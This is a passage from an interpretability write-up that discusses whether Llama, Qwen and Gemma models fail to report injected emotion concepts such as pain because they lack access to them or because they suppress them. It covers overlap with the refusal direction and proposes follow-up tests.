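For pain, the evidence for suppression is weak. The models carry information that would distinguish pain from sadness but show little sign of using it when they answer questions about themselves, which favours missing access. By contrast, for joy, calm and some topics in Qwen2.5-7B, the state raises the probability of the right answer, but usually not by enough to change the model's answer.

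### What Ferrara leaves unsettled

Ferrara doesn't claim to have determined whether a route exists but is unused, or doesn't exist. He also didn't test whether something like refusal blocks the report. He compared the pain direction with the difference between activations on requests that assistants often decline and activations on harmless requests, and found little overlap (a cosine of at most 0.05 in Llama and 0.10 in Qwen2.5-7B). But he didn't check that this difference controls refusal in these models, or remove it.

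Low overlap with the refusal direction wouldn't rule out such a block. In Gemma, the axis that separated detected concepts from missed ones was almost at right angles to the refusal direction, yet removing that direction raised detection sharply. The same test on injected pain would need sham trials and matched false questions, because removing the refusal direction also makes models more likely to claim feelings.

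Ferrara proposes a better version of the test at the answer position. A researcher would measure how sustained steering changes the activations there, add that difference to a report without steering, and do the same with a trained reporter. If only the trained reporter named pain, the difference would contain enough information for a report, and the untrained model would be failing to use it. If the untrained model named pain too, something in the original experiment must have kept that information from affecting its answer.

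The results cover two model families, and the largest model has 32 billion parameters. Ferrara ran the extra question formats, the transfer test and the injection at the answer position only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. So almost all the evidence separating the two explanations comes from small models, whereas Lindsey found that much more capable models detected injected concepts most often.
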